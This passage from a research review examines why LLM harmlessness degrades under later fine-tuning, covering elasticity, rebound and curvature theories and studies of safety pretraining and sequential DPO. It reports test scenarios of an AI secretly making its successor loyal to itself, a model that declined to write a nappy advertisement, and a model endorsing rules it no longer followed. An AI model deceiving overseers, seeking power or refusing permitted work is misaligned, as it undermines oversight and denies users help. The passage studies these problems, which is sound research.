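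A third stage whose reward is the same for all three answers would change nothing, because it would multiply every probability by the same number. So the theorem predicts that a reward with no bearing on a harmful request does not change the answer to that request.

### What the theorem requires

The penalty has to be the usual reverse KL divergence, averaged over the new model's own answers. Wachi and colleagues point out that their proof depends on multiplying exponentials, which other penalties don't produce. If the average ran over the reference model's answers instead, the optimum would be β × π_ref(y) / (c − r(y)), where c is a constant. Multiplying two such fractions doesn't give the fraction for the combined objective.

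The second stage must also use the first stage's model as its reference. If the safety stage in the example started from the helpful model's weights but measured its penalty from the original reference model, its optimum would be 0.07, 0.47 and 0.47, the same as if the helpfulness stage had never happened.

Finally, each stage has to reach its exact optimum on every prompt. Real stages stop early and learn from limited data and partly wrong scores. Wachi and colleagues derived upper bounds on the resulting losses in helpfulness and safety, assuming both scores are linear functions of shared features. The bounds grow exponentially with the errors in the scores and in λ, divided by β. A combined error of 0.1 contributes a factor of about 7 when β is 0.1, and about 485 million when β is 0.01. When β is that low, the bounds are too loose to be useful, though actual training may still go well.

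The theorem also treats prompts as independent, so for a prompt that a stage doesn't use, every set of answers counts as equally optimal. It can't represent how training a real network on some prompts changes its answers to the rest.

### The test on Alpaca-7B

Wachi and colleagues tested their method on Alpaca-7B, mostly using DPO for both stages. The training data came from more than 30,000 expert evaluations that rank pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 compared the trained models' answers with the starting model's, judging helpfulness on 129 ordinary prompts and harmlessness on 83 provocative ones. The researchers kept the prompts separate because, in early experiments, models trained for safety had seemed more helpful than they were.

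Training on safety after helpfulness made the model much more harmless and only slightly less helpful. Changing β/λ moved the result along a trade-off curve, as the theory predicts. The resulting models did better on both objectives than those trained with Safe RLHF.

The two orders gave broadly comparable models, which supports the theorem. But the results did differ somewhat, especially when safety came first and β/λ was 0.01. Wachi and colleagues suspect that the network could not represent the ideal model well or that DPO did not reach its optimum, but they have no definite explanation.

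Different settings may explain part of the gap. The first stage used a penalty strength of 0.1 when helpfulness came first and 0.01 when safety came first. If β/λ was the second stage's penalty strength in both orders, as it is in the published algorithm, the exceptional run put ten times as much weight on helpfulness as any run in the other order. In that case, the theorem would not predict the same model.

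Another result is harder to reconcile with the ideal case, in which either DPO or KTO should work in either stage. KTO is an alternative to DPO that learns from answers labelled good or bad instead of from pairs. Using KTO for helpfulness and then DPO for safety worked well, but using DPO for helpfulness and then KTO for safety did significantly worse than using DPO for both.

### Why supervised fine-tuning is different

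Ordinary supervised fine-tuning has no KL penalty or reference model, so its optimum is a model that gives each answer as often as the examples do. If half the examples for a harmful request offer a safe alternative and half refuse, the model at the optimum gives each of these answers with probability 0.5 and any other answer with probability 0, whatever its probabilities were before fine-tuning.

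It therefore breaks the theorem's requirements for a reverse KL penalty and for a reference model that carries the previous stage's result forward. The theorem also requires training to reach the optimum, but here the exact optimum would erase everything the model learned earlier on prompts that the examples cover. Earlier behaviour survives on those prompts only because training stops before that point.

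Benign fine-tuning data usually contains no harmful requests. How the model then answers them depends on the path the weights take during training, which the theorem doesn't describe. The theories below address this gap. Each describes how well the model keeps some aligned behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, but none also describes over-refusal. They can predict that the balance will move, but they are much less useful for predicting whether the trade-off gets worse.

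### Elasticity

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, proposed that models are "elastic", meaning that after further training they tend to return to the behaviour they learned in pretraining. They attributed this to the pretraining data vastly outnumbering the alignment data.

The theory treats a language model as a program for compressing text, a standard equivalence because a model that predicts text well can also encode it in few bits. Ji and colleagues represent each dataset as a tree of possible answers and assume that a larger model can capture the tree to a greater depth. They also assume that the datasets are independent and that the branch probabilities in each tree follow the same Pareto distribution, in which a few branches hold much of the total. They then consider one model fitted jointly to a large pretraining dataset, a small alignment dataset,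 and an even smaller dataset for later fine-tuning.

Ji and colleagues' main result is that as the fine-tuning dataset grows, the model's compression of the alignment data changes roughly k times as fast as its compression of the pretraining data, where k is the size of the pretraining dataset divided by the size of the alignment dataset. With 10 trillion tokens of pretraining data and 1 billion of alignment data, k would be 10,000. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weak spring much further than the stiff one.

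The theorem is weaker support for elasticity than it first appears. It describes a model fitted to all three datasets at once, but a real fine-tuning stage uses only the third. The paper also interprets an increase in its measure as worse compression, although it defines the measure as a constant minus the compression rate, so an increase should mean better compression. The theorem may be right about the relative size of the two changes, but it doesn't establish that alignment gets worse.

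The experiments are more persuasive. In one set, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 and Llama-3 models and saved copies along the way. They then trained later copies on earlier copies' answers, and vice versa. The first direction produced a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, although the gap ranged from 0.0002 to 0.096. They take this as evidence that models resist moving away from pretraining. But the two directions used different texts, and the earlier copies' answers may have been easier to predict.

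A second set of experiments tested for "rebound". The researchers trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe answers, then on between 100 and 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with more safe training started out safer, but their safety fell faster and ended up lower. The decline was steep at first and then levelled off, as one would expect if the models were being pulled back to an earlier state. Training on positive and then negative film reviews gave the same pattern.

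Rebound was stronger in larger Qwen models (the sizes compared were 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights) and in copies of TinyLlama saved later in pretraining. On the film reviews, it also appeared when the reversal used DPO, and when the researchers trained on negative reviews first and positive ones second. This last result suggests that models rebound from whatever they learned most recently, good or bad.

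Elasticity predicts that harmlessness is fragile when developers teach it with little data at the end of training, and that more safety training of the same kind won't fix this. The KL theorem implies that more safety training would help, because a stronger safety stage adds a larger term to the odds, which later stages need more reward to overcome. The rebound experiments favour elasticity on this point, but most of them used supervised fine-tuning, to which the theorem doesn't apply. They also trained the models on the opposite behaviour, which is a harsher test than benign fine-tuning.

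### Rebound and driving forces

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, analyse supervised fine-tuning step by step. They track an alignment score, S, which is the probability that the model gives an answer a judge considers aligned. They predict how S changes using a kernel, a table of numbers that describes how a training step on one piece of text affects the model's answers to another. They assume that the kernel's relative structure stays roughly stable during fine-tuning.

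The simplest version has answers of one token and no spillover from one token to another. One small training step then changes S by

learning rate × S × (1 − S) × (driving force + rebound force)

The driving force is the overlap between the training data and the model's aligned answers, minus the overlap between the training data and its unaligned answers. The rebound force depends only on the model:

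rebound force = −S × A + (1 − S) × U

Here A measures how concentrated the aligned answers are, and U does the same for the unaligned ones. Each is the sum of the squared probabilities within its group, so it equals 1 if the model always gives the same answer within that group and 0.1 if it chooses evenly among ten.

Suppose a model gives safe answers 90% of the time and spreads its unsafe answers evenly over ten wordings. If all its safe answers are the same canned refusal, the rebound force is −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1, or −0.89. If it also spreads its safe answers evenly over ten wordings, the force is only −0.08. The theory's main practical prediction is therefore that narrow safety training is easier to reverse than varied safety training.

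"Rebound" means something different here than in the elasticity theory. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of the answers in the data and lowers the probability of the model's current answers. The driving force is the effect of this increase on S, and the rebound force is the effect of the decrease. If the data match the model's current answers, the two forces cancel. The formula doesn't include pretraining. When the safe and unsafe answers are equally concentrated, the rebound force pushes the model towards an even split between them, whatever its behaviour was before alignment.

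Huang and colleagues tested these ideas on base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B that had been lightly trained to follow instructions. They trained Llama and Gemma on safe answers and then on unsafe ones, with 8,192 examples for each stage. The models quickly returned to their original level of safety, regardless of how long the first stage lasted. Models that had learned to behave badly from harmful advice also recovered after a few steps of training on good advice.

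To test the effect of variety, the researchers prepared four sets of safe answers to the same harmful requests. One repeated a single refusal, another used ten refusals, a third contained answers written by Qwen3-8B, and the last contained those answers rewritten in ten styles. Models trained on the less varied sets lost safety faster, even when the next stage used Alpaca, an ordinary instruction dataset. This fits the theory, but a one-line refusal and a written answer also differ in length and content, so variety may not be the whole explanation.

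In one experiment, Huang and colleagues added a third stage that repeated the first stage's training. They started it from models whose safety had fallen back to within half a percentage point of the original level. The longer the first stage had lasted, the faster these models became safe again. The researchers call this "rehearsal priming".

They also found a direct trace of the earlier training. In one run with Gemma-2-2B, the original model gave the tokens of the first stage's safe answers a typical probability of 25% each. A model that had received 1,024 steps of safety training and later lost the resulting behaviour still gave them 35%. Elasticity alone doesn't explain why the trace grows with the length of the first stage. The result resembles the worked example, in which a safety stage continued to affect the odds after compliance had risen, but the mechanism differs because the experiment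 used no KL penalty. Part of the trace may be familiarity with the wording of the safe answers, although the faster recovery suggests that the trace also affects behaviour.

Harmful training also leaves a trace. Models that had learned harmful behaviour and then unlearned it relearned it faster, so a good test result after repair doesn't guarantee that the repair will last. Huang and colleagues say their experiments are consistent with the theory but don't measure the forces directly, which would be impractical in models of this size. Their final formula covers only supervised fine-tuning with limited data.

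### The curvature argument

Neither of these theories fully explains why training on a task like school mathematics would affect refusals. Geometrically, an effect seems unlikely. A model has billions of weights, and if harmlessness is sensitive to changes in only a few directions, training on an unrelated task is unlikely to move the weights in those directions. If a model with 3 billion weights had 1,000 sensitive directions, only about one part in 3 million of a random update's squared length would lie in them.

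Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that this reassurance holds only at the start of fine-tuning. Their theory measures the loss of alignment as the KL divergence between the old model and the new one on prompts that test the aligned behaviour. For simplicity, it assumes that the old model behaves ideally on these prompts. For small changes to the weights, the loss is then

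½ × Δθᵀ F Δθ

where Δθ is the change in the weights and F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the model's output reacts to a change in each direction.

The theory then assumes what Springer and colleagues call the alignment instability condition, which has three parts. First, a few directions account for nearly all the sensitivity in F. Second, the first fine-tuning steps lie almost entirely outside these directions. Third, the fine-tuning path bends towards them, because the direction that best improves performance on the new task changes as the weights change.

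If g is the direction of steepest increase in the fine-tuning loss at the start and t is training time, the weights move by approximately

−t × g + ½ × t² × (the rate at which g changes along its own direction)

Of the two terms, only the second can point into the sensitive directions, so movement in those directions grows with t². The loss of alignment depends on the square of that movement, so it grows at least as fast as t⁴. Doubling the training time multiplies this minimum by 16. If the task pushed in the sensitive directions from the start, the loss would begin immediately but grow only with t².

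The curvature explanation predicts that alignment can look stable and then fail quickly, and that methods which keep only the first updates away from the sensitive directions will eventually stop working. Huang and colleagues' formula also predicts that safety will fall slowly at first, because S × (1 − S) is small when a model is almost always safe. A sudden drop in safety is therefore not enough to show that curvature is the cause.

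The loss of alignment that Springer and colleagues call inevitable follows only if all three parts of the condition hold. Their experiments support the first part. Using 100 safe answers, they found that sensitivity was concentrated in a few directions. They did not measure the bending, because that would take too much computation, so the fourth-power law remains untested.

They tested a simpler measure instead, the overlap between the total change in the weights and the sensitive directions. They fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets, and a judge model rated the harmfulness of their answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 to 5. The results for five of the datasets were:

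| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Qwen3-1.7B, all weights | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| School mathematics | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.07 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
| 100 ordinary instructions, selected by gradient | 3.15 | 3.68 | 1.18 | 3.70 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.92 | 3.86 | 2.46 | 3.65 |
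| Openly harmful answers | 4.55 | 3.98 | 4.89 | 4.51 |

When training could change all the weights, overlap was high for the harmful answers and the bad advice and much lower for most of the ordinary data. But overlap did not show that the selected instructions were dangerous, and training on mathematics made Qwen almost as harmful as training on bad medical advice did. With LoRA, overlap had no clear relation to harmfulness. Springer and colleagues write that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but two of the LoRA results for Llama are slightly below the starting score.

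The theory predicts that behaviour will drift, but it does not predict the direction, because its measure of loss counts any departure from the old model's answers, including a politer refusal or a new tendency to refuse harmless requests. Experiments show that the drift is usually towards compliance.

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* places alignment in a few sharply sensitive directions. A later paper, *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), reports instead that alignment makes the model's safety behaviour less sensitive to small weight changes. Benign fine-tuning then concentrates sensitivity again in some of the last layers. According to this account, the model still represents a request as harmful, but that representation no longer reliably leads to a refusal. If so, a repair would only need to restore the connection between the representation and the refusal.

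## Pretraining experiments: what carries through post-training

If elasticity pulls models back towards what they learned in pretraining, developers could try teaching harmlessness during pretraining. Several groups have tested this by pretraining models on different data and then putting them through the same, or nearly the same, later stages. Any large difference that remains should come from pretraining.

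*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment that made human preference scores part of pretraining. The resulting models, with around 100 million parameters, produced less toxic text than models trained on the preferences only during fine-tuning. Later experiments use larger models and follow them through more training stages.

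### Documents about well-behaved AI

*Alignment Pretraining* tests the hypothesis that stories and articles about rogue AI teach models to behave the same way. Its models have 6.9 billion weights and were pretrained on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by midtraining, a shorter stage on 50 billion tokens of better data. Only the text about AI differed between models.

For one model, they used a word list to remove documents that discussed AI or that mentioned an intelligent machine alongside a word such as "manipulates". This removed 9.3% of the pretraining data, which they replaced with repeats of other documents. They trained other models on all the web text plus synthetic documents, such as news articles and film plots, in which an AI faces a high-stakes decision. The AI chose well in one set of documents and badly in the other. When added throughout training, these documents made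 up about 1% of the text.

The test has 4,174 scenarios with two options each. In one, an AI designing its successor can either give it the goals the developers specified or secretly make it loyal to the current AI. The synthetic documents covered 2,671 of these scenarios and left out the other 1,503.

All the models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO, which included over 100,000 safety examples. The table shows the share of misaligned choices in the scenarios the documents covered. For the last column, the models had a system prompt with the instruction to be "helpful, honest, and harmless".

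| Pretraining data | Before post-training | After, no standing instructions | After, with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 35% | 34% |
| Filtered | 31% | 31% | 28% |
| Well-behaved AI, throughout | 9% | 13% | 9% |
| Well-behaved AI, midtraining only | 6% | 24% | 14% |
| Well-behaved AI, final 1 billion tokens only | 1% | 15% | 9% |
| Misaligned AI, throughout | 51% | 27% | 21% |
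| Misaligned AI, midtraining only | 67% | 45% | 42% |
| Misaligned AI, final 1 billion tokens only | 74% | 46% | 43% |

With the instructions, training on documents about well-behaved AI cut misaligned choices from 34% to 9%. On scenarios without matching documents, the rate fell from 31% to 7%, so the model had not just memorised answers. How closely the documents resemble the test probably still matters, because long stories about virtuous AI characters worked much less well in a separate comparison.

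Post-training narrowed the gap between the unfiltered model and the best one from 36 percentage points to 22 when neither had standing instructions. The best model got slightly worse, with its rate rising from 9% to 13%. The researchers attribute the rise to a mismatch between the post-training safety data, which mostly covered misuse by users, and their test, which covers deception and power-seeking by the AI itself. The prompt wording also changed between the two measurements, but this explains little of the rise, since the rate was still 12% when the instructions said "You are an AI assistant."

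The rise was larger in models that saw the documents only late in training. Adding them in the final billion tokens cut the rate to 1%, but post-training brought it back up to 15%. A test right after pretraining can therefore overstate how much of an improvement will last. Even so, with the "helpful, honest, and harmless" instructions, this model matched the one that had seen about ten times as many synthetic tokens.

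The 25-point advantage may also depend on fairly weak post-training. Under the same instructions, the released 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model made misaligned choices only 8% of the time, and OLMo 3 did so 13% of the time. Their data and training differ in many ways, but the scores suggest that a model can do well on this test without being specially trained on documents about well-behaved AI.

### When bad examples help

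Adding documents about misaligned AI throughout made the model worse before post-training (51%) but better than the unfiltered model afterwards (21% against 34%). *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern with toxic text. Models that saw more of it in pretraining were more toxic at first but easier to detoxify later, although too much appeared to reduce this benefit. Perhaps a model needs to see some bad behaviour before post-training can teach it what to avoid.

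That can't be the whole explanation, because the same kind of documents raised the final rate to about 42% when the model saw them only late in training. The late models also saw about a tenth as many, so either timing or quantity could be responsible. In the model that saw the documents throughout, the rate fell early in midtraining even though their share of the data stayed the same. The researchers have no clear explanation, and they didn't repeat the pretraining runs to see how much results vary by chance.

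The pattern does not seem unique to their models. In most settings of OpenAI's 2026 follow-up, *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, documents about misaligned AI helped as much as documents about aligned AI. Making the model familiar with the relevant ideas may matter more than showing it good conduct.

### Further training after post-training

*Alignment Pretraining* then trained its finished models on another 1.86 million conversations of multiple-choice questions and Python programming. The rates of misaligned choices stayed close to their levels after post-training, which counts against a strong version of elasticity. However, the experiment tested only one mixture of tasks, and the multiple-choice questions came from data the models had already seen in midtraining.

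By contrast, fine-tuning the models on harmful data (bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless suggestions about extreme sports) made all of them misaligned well beyond those subjects. No pretraining condition gave consistent protection. The pretraining documents changed the models' usual choices but did not make those choices hard to overturn.

### Rewriting harmful web text

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested harmful compliance more directly. They rated the harmfulness of web text from 0 to 5 and used a language model to rewrite the moderately harmful text, adding context and warnings. In one example, a caption for a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. They turned the most harmful text into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request, then turned those dialogues into moral lessons.

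They also inserted a special tag at random points in harmful passages, so the model learned to associate the tag with harm. When the model writes an answer, a method called SafeBeam keeps several possible continuations and, at each step, drops the half most likely to produce the tag next.

Maini and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion weights. Before post-training, the ordinary model completed 44% of harmful prompts, compared with 11% for the safety-pretrained one. Supervised fine-tuning that included refusals then brought harmful compliance close to zero for both, so anyone testing the models at that stage would have concluded that the pretraining data made no difference.

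The difference came back when the researchers fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

| Pretraining data | Harmful compliance after mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Unmodified text | 38.8% |
| Only text rated 0 | 43.8% |
| Text rated 0, plus rewritten text | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 20.0% |
| The same, plus harm tags and SafeBeam | 8.4% |

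These results fit elasticity better than those from *Alignment Pretraining* do. After mathematics training, the ordinary model was close to its original 44%, and the safety-pretrained one was again much safer. However, the tests before and after post-training used different prompts, so the figures may be similar partly by coincidence.

Pretraining on only the safest text gave a worse result than pretraining on all the text. Maini and colleagues argue that a model that has never seen harmful material doesn't learn how to respond to it. This is plausible, but a five-point difference is weak evidence without repeated pretraining runs. The drop from 38.8% to 20.0% is more convincing, and it doesn't depend on SafeBeam. The last row combines a change in training with a change in how the model generates its answers, so not all of that improvement comes from the weights.

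The tags needed to be present from pretraining. Harmful compliance after mathematics training was about 30% when the researchers introduced the tags only in supervised fine-tuning, compared with about 8% when they used them in both stages.

### When to start

Maini and colleagues used the modified data from the beginning of pretraining. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) introduced the same kinds of data after 0%, 20% or 60% of a 600-billion-token run, using only safe text until then. A fourth model was trained only on safe text throughout.

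Before post-training, the 20% and 60% starts gave the safest models with ordinary text generation, and the model trained only on safe text was the least safe. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, a start at 20% worked best. With SafeBeam, starting at the beginning worked best.

Sam and colleagues suggest that a model benefits from learning general language and facts before it learns about harm. But SafeBeam depends on a strong association between the tag and harmful text, which more training should strengthen. Their measurements inside the models support this, since a simple classifier separated safe from harmful text most accurately when the tagged data was included from the start.

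But an earlier start also means more safety data. A model that starts at 0% trains on the modified mixture for all 600 billion tokens, while one that starts at 60% trains on it for only 240 billion. Quantity alone can't explain why starting at 20% worked better than starting at 0% with ordinary generation, but it could explain why SafeBeam did best with the earliest start. An experiment that held the amount of safety data fixed would separate the effect of timing from that of quantity.

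### What happened to helpfulness

Neither Maini and colleagues nor Sam and colleagues compare over-refusal before and after fine-tuning their models on mathematics, so their results can't show whether the models kept the same balance between helpfulness and harmlessness.

They do report over-refusal for their models in general. Maini and colleagues tested 300 harmless requests that sound harmful and found that safety pretraining did not increase over-refusal, although they acknowledge a modest increase in their introduction. Sam and colleagues used ordinary requests, which are a weaker test because few of them sound dangerous. Starting at 0% or 20% slightly improved compliance with these requests. With SafeBeam, earlier starts led to slightly more refusals but made the remaining answers more helpful.

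An outside test of SafeLM, the model that Maini and colleagues released, was less favourable. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) found that SafeLM responded helpfully to 89% of ordinary requests, compared with 94% for their own baseline of the same size. On a test of following precise instructions, SafeLM scored 13% and the baseline 27%. SafeLM also refused to write an advertisement for nappies because the product was for children. The two models had different post-training, so pretraining may not be the cause, but the result shows that a safety-pretrained model can end up with a poor balance between helpfulness and harmlessness.

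Losses in capability were smaller. In Maini and colleagues' experiments, average scores on nine benchmarks were 42.8% with unmodified text and 42.9% with rewritten text, refusals and moral lessons. These small models scored close to chance on some of the benchmarks, so their scores had little room to fall. In *Alignment Pretraining*, adding documents about well-behaved AI throughout training lowered the average on seven benchmarks from 49% to 45%, while adding them late lowered it to 47%. Adding documents about misaligned AI throughout training lowered it to 46%, so the loss probably has little to do with teaching good behaviour. The researchers did not measure over-refusal, and their scenarios don't test whether a model helps users do harm.

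Li, Tang and colleagues give a clearer example of a trade-off, using models with 135 million weights that they trained on invented medical facts. A request was harmful if it asked which drug would cause a dangerous condition. When they removed only the statements that directly answered such requests, the model still answered 43% of them after benign fine-tuning, because it could work backwards from statements about side effects. Removing all mention of dangerous conditions brought the rate close to zero but reduced accuracy on legitimate questions from 73% to 54%. Some of that loss was inevitable, since the legitimate questions included ones about dangerous side effects.

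Better results came from a method that adds a short safety judgement after each passage of pretraining text and trains the model to write the same judgements in its answers. After fine-tuning, this model answered only 2% of harmful requests and correctly answered 75% of legitimate ones. On this narrow task, a different training method improved the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness.

### Later stages can cancel the benefit

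Adding safety judgements to pretraining reduced harmful compliance only when post-training used them too. Li, Tang and colleagues tested this on models with 1.7 billion weights by supplying the first few characters of a harmful answer and letting the model continue. Harmful compliance was 64% without the judgements, 65% with them in pretraining alone, 18% with them in post-training alone, and 7% with them in both.

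Benign fine-tuning gave a similar result. The model with judgements in both stages almost never complied with harmful requests after mathematics training, but the researchers had replayed about 30 earlier examples and changed the chat format to prompt a judgement before each answer. Without these aids, its rate of harmful compliance rose to about 21%. With them, a model that had learned the judgements only in post-training also rarely complied, so the pretraining stage added little protection against this kind of fine-tuning.

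Pretraining on the judgements may matter less for larger models. Li, Tang and colleagues tested models with 135 million to 4 billion weights, and at every size, those trained on the judgements in both stages complied least with harmful requests. But among models trained on them only in post-training, the larger ones were better at recognising unsafe text, which closed part of the gap.

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested models with up to 110 billion weights, though they studied a motivation rather than harmlessness. The models assigned crews to trading ships. They learned to follow a charter of fair rules from synthetic documents in midtraining, and were then fine-tuned on 8,192 examples in which the fair choice was also the most profitable. When the two choices later differed, the largest model followed the charter 90% of the time.

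Replacing 164 of the fine-tuning examples with ones that favoured profit cut this to 13%. Those 164 were the only examples with evidence about which motive to follow, so the drop is weaker evidence of fragility than it first appears. The finding is still worrying for developers, because the altered model continued to endorse the charter in conversation about as often as before. Models with 12 and 27 billion weights were also sensitive to conflicting examples, so greater size did not solve the problem.

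Midtraining can strongly influence a model's values when later training is compatible with more than one motive. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with identical later fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on which documents they were midtrained on.

The kind of later training also matters. In a model with 26 billion weights, Baines and colleagues found that midtraining raised adherence to the charter by 34 points when followed by supervised fine-tuning, but by only 8 points when followed by reinforcement learning without written reasoning. Neither *Alignment Pretraining* nor the two studies of rewritten web text included a reinforcement learning stage. Results from the large developers conflict. Baines and colleagues report that OpenAI found the effects of midtraining tended to disappear when post-training taught models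 to reason, while researchers at Anthropic found that such effects could last through reinforcement learning.

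## Experiments that train on one objective and then the other

Two studies from 2026 used DPO to train models for helpfulness and then for harmlessness, repeated the experiment in the opposite order, and measured both after every stage. In both studies, harmlessness survived training on the other objective better than helpfulness did. But both orders produced nearly the same final balance, which suggests that much of the asymmetry comes from how strongly each stage changes the model, and little from the order of the stages.

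### Sequential DPO on four datasets

*Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (Bhandari, Fay and colleagues, 2026) started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained as an assistant. Each stage trained LoRA adapters on up to 9,000 preference pairs, and the second stage used the first stage's model as its reference. Each of four datasets supplied two objectives. HH-RLHF, the human comparisons from Bai and colleagues, has separate prompts for helpfulness and harmlessness. In PKU-SafeRLHF, each pair of answers has a ranking for each of those two objectives. HelpSteer2 covered verbosity and coherence, and UltraFeedback covered instruction following and honesty.

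The models wrote no answers in the tests. Bhandari and colleagues instead calculated how probable each model found the two answers in held-out pairs. Call the probability of the preferred answer divided by that of the rejected one the odds. The margin for a pair is then

β × [ ln(odds in the trained model) − ln(odds in the original model) ]

If the original model assigns the preferred answer twice the probability of the other and the trained model assigns it 20 times the probability, the margin is β × ln 10, or about 0.69 at the β of 0.3 used here. Accuracy is the share of pairs with a positive margin, so the original model scores 50% by definition. An accuracy of 96% on harmlessness means that training raised the probability of the harmless answer relative to the other on 96% of pairs, not that the model refuses 96% of harmful requests.

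The table shows what happened to the first objective when the second stage trained on the other one.

| Dataset and first objective | Margin after first stage | Margin after second | Accuracy after first stage | Accuracy after second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, harmlessness | 0.925 | 0.707 | 67.0% | 61.4% |
| HH-RLHF, helpfulness | 0.731 | 0.228 | 66.1% | 55.4% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, harmlessness | 14.071 | 16.930 | 95.6% | 95.9% |
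| PKU-SafeRLHF, helpfulness | 0.622 | 1.230 | 67.3% | 57.4% |

On HH-RLHF, the harmlessness margin fell by 23.6% and the helpfulness margin by 68.8%. On PKU-SafeRLHF, harmlessness didn't fall, but helpfulness lost most of its accuracy gain.

### Two orders, nearly the same balance

In the HH-RLHF results, harmlessness training lowered the helpfulness margin by about the same amount whether or not the model had just been trained on helpfulness. The margin fell by 0.503 in the model that had just had helpfulness training and by 0.508 in the original model, which had not. These losses therefore seem to be a direct effect of harmlessness training, rather than the model forgetting what the first stage taught.

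Wachi and colleagues' theorem on the order of stages predicts this. Margins are logarithms of odds, so the margin after both stages should be the sum of the effects that each kind of training has on the original model, in either order.

| Objective measured | Trained alone | Other objective alone | Sum | Trained first | Trained second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, harmlessness | 0.93 | −0.36 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
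| HH-RLHF, helpfulness | 0.73 | −0.51 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, harmlessness | 14.07 | 1.32 | 15.39 | 16.93 | 13.18 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, helpfulness | 0.62 | 0.76 | 1.38 | 1.23 | 1.58 |
| HelpSteer2, verbosity | 4.05 | −0.36 | 3.69 | 3.78 | 3.78 |
| HelpSteer2, coherence | 0.93 | −0.01 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 1.02 |
| UltraFeedback, instruction following | 8.20 | 6.15 | 14.35 | 15.11 | 15.75 |
| UltraFeedback, honesty | 5.33 | 7.47 | 12.80 | 13.11 | 13.57 |

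The sums come close to the measured margins in most rows, although no stage reached its exact optimum. The remaining gaps, such as 0.56 against 0.71 for harmlessness on HH-RLHF, are hard to interpret because Bhandari and colleagues used only one random seed.

If each stage had a fixed effect, harmlessness would lose 0.36 of 0.93, or 39%, compared with the observed 23.6%, and helpfulness would lose 0.51 of 0.73, or 69%, close to the observed 68.8%. A large asymmetry would therefore appear even if neither kind of training were more durable, because the harmlessness stage moved the model further. Only the difference between 39% and 23.6% needs another explanation.

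The second stage moved the balance every time, but a developer who swapped the stages would have ended up with nearly the same result. On HH-RLHF, the final accuracies were 61.4% for harmlessness and 57.8% for helpfulness when harmlessness was trained first, and 59.7% and 55.4% when helpfulness was trained first. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the final models from the two orders differed by 0.5 points on harmlessness and 1.3 on helpfulness.

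### What the averages hide

On PKU-SafeRLHF, the average helpfulness margin nearly doubled after harmlessness training, from 0.622 to 1.230, but helpfulness accuracy fell by about 10 points. This can happen because a few large gains in margin can outweigh many small losses. If the margin rises by 10 on one pair in ten and falls by 0.5 on each of the other nine, the average rises even though most pairs get worse. Accuracy is therefore the better measure of how widespread the loss was.

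Bhandari and colleagues therefore also tracked each pair separately, using the average log-probability per token so that long answers would not dominate. When harmlessness training followed helpfulness training on HH-RLHF, only 39.3% of the helpfulness pairs improved. The loss was greatest in the quarter of pairs on which the model had been most confident, and almost absent in the least confident quarter. In the opposite order, 47.5% of the harmlessness pairs improved even though the average fell slightly. Many pairs can therefore change by more than the average, in both directions, and some of those that get worse may involve requests a developer cares about.

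The concentration among confident pairs may be partly an effect of the sorting, since pairs with unusually high margins at one measurement tend to have less extreme ones at the next. Sorting can't fully explain it, because on UltraFeedback the most confident pairs gained by far the most.

### Do the objectives pull in opposite directions?

If helpfulness and harmlessness required opposite changes to the weights, training on one would directly undo the other. To test whether they do, Bhandari and colleagues compared the gradients of the current and previous objectives at several points in the second stage. A gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the weights would alter the training loss fastest. The measure of comparison was the cosine between the two gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

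The average cosine was between −0.007 and 0.028 in all eight runs. Bhandari and colleagues take this as evidence against direct opposition and suggest indirect causes, such as drift or a difference in signal strength. They call the evidence suggestive because it covers only the LoRA weights and one fixed batch of earlier examples.

The near-zero cosines between the two objectives' gradients are evidence against a direct conflict, but the UltraFeedback runs show that this measure can miss large effects. In those runs, training on instruction following alone raised the honesty margin by 7.47, so the two objectives clearly helped each other, yet the cosines were only 0.004 and −0.001. The measure could miss conflict in the same way. Gradients from small batches are noisy, and a weak but consistent effect can add up over hundreds of steps while the noise cancels out.

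A second test compared the adapter's change during the second stage with its values after the first. These were also at right angles, but this has little bearing on the question. One of the two thin tables in each part of a LoRA adapter starts as random numbers. With the usual initialisation and an adapter of this size, those numbers have a combined length of about 48.9, and the first-stage adapters had lengths between 48.8 and 49.4. The test therefore compared the second stage mostly with random starting values, and hardly at all with what the first stage had learned.

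### Agents that use tools

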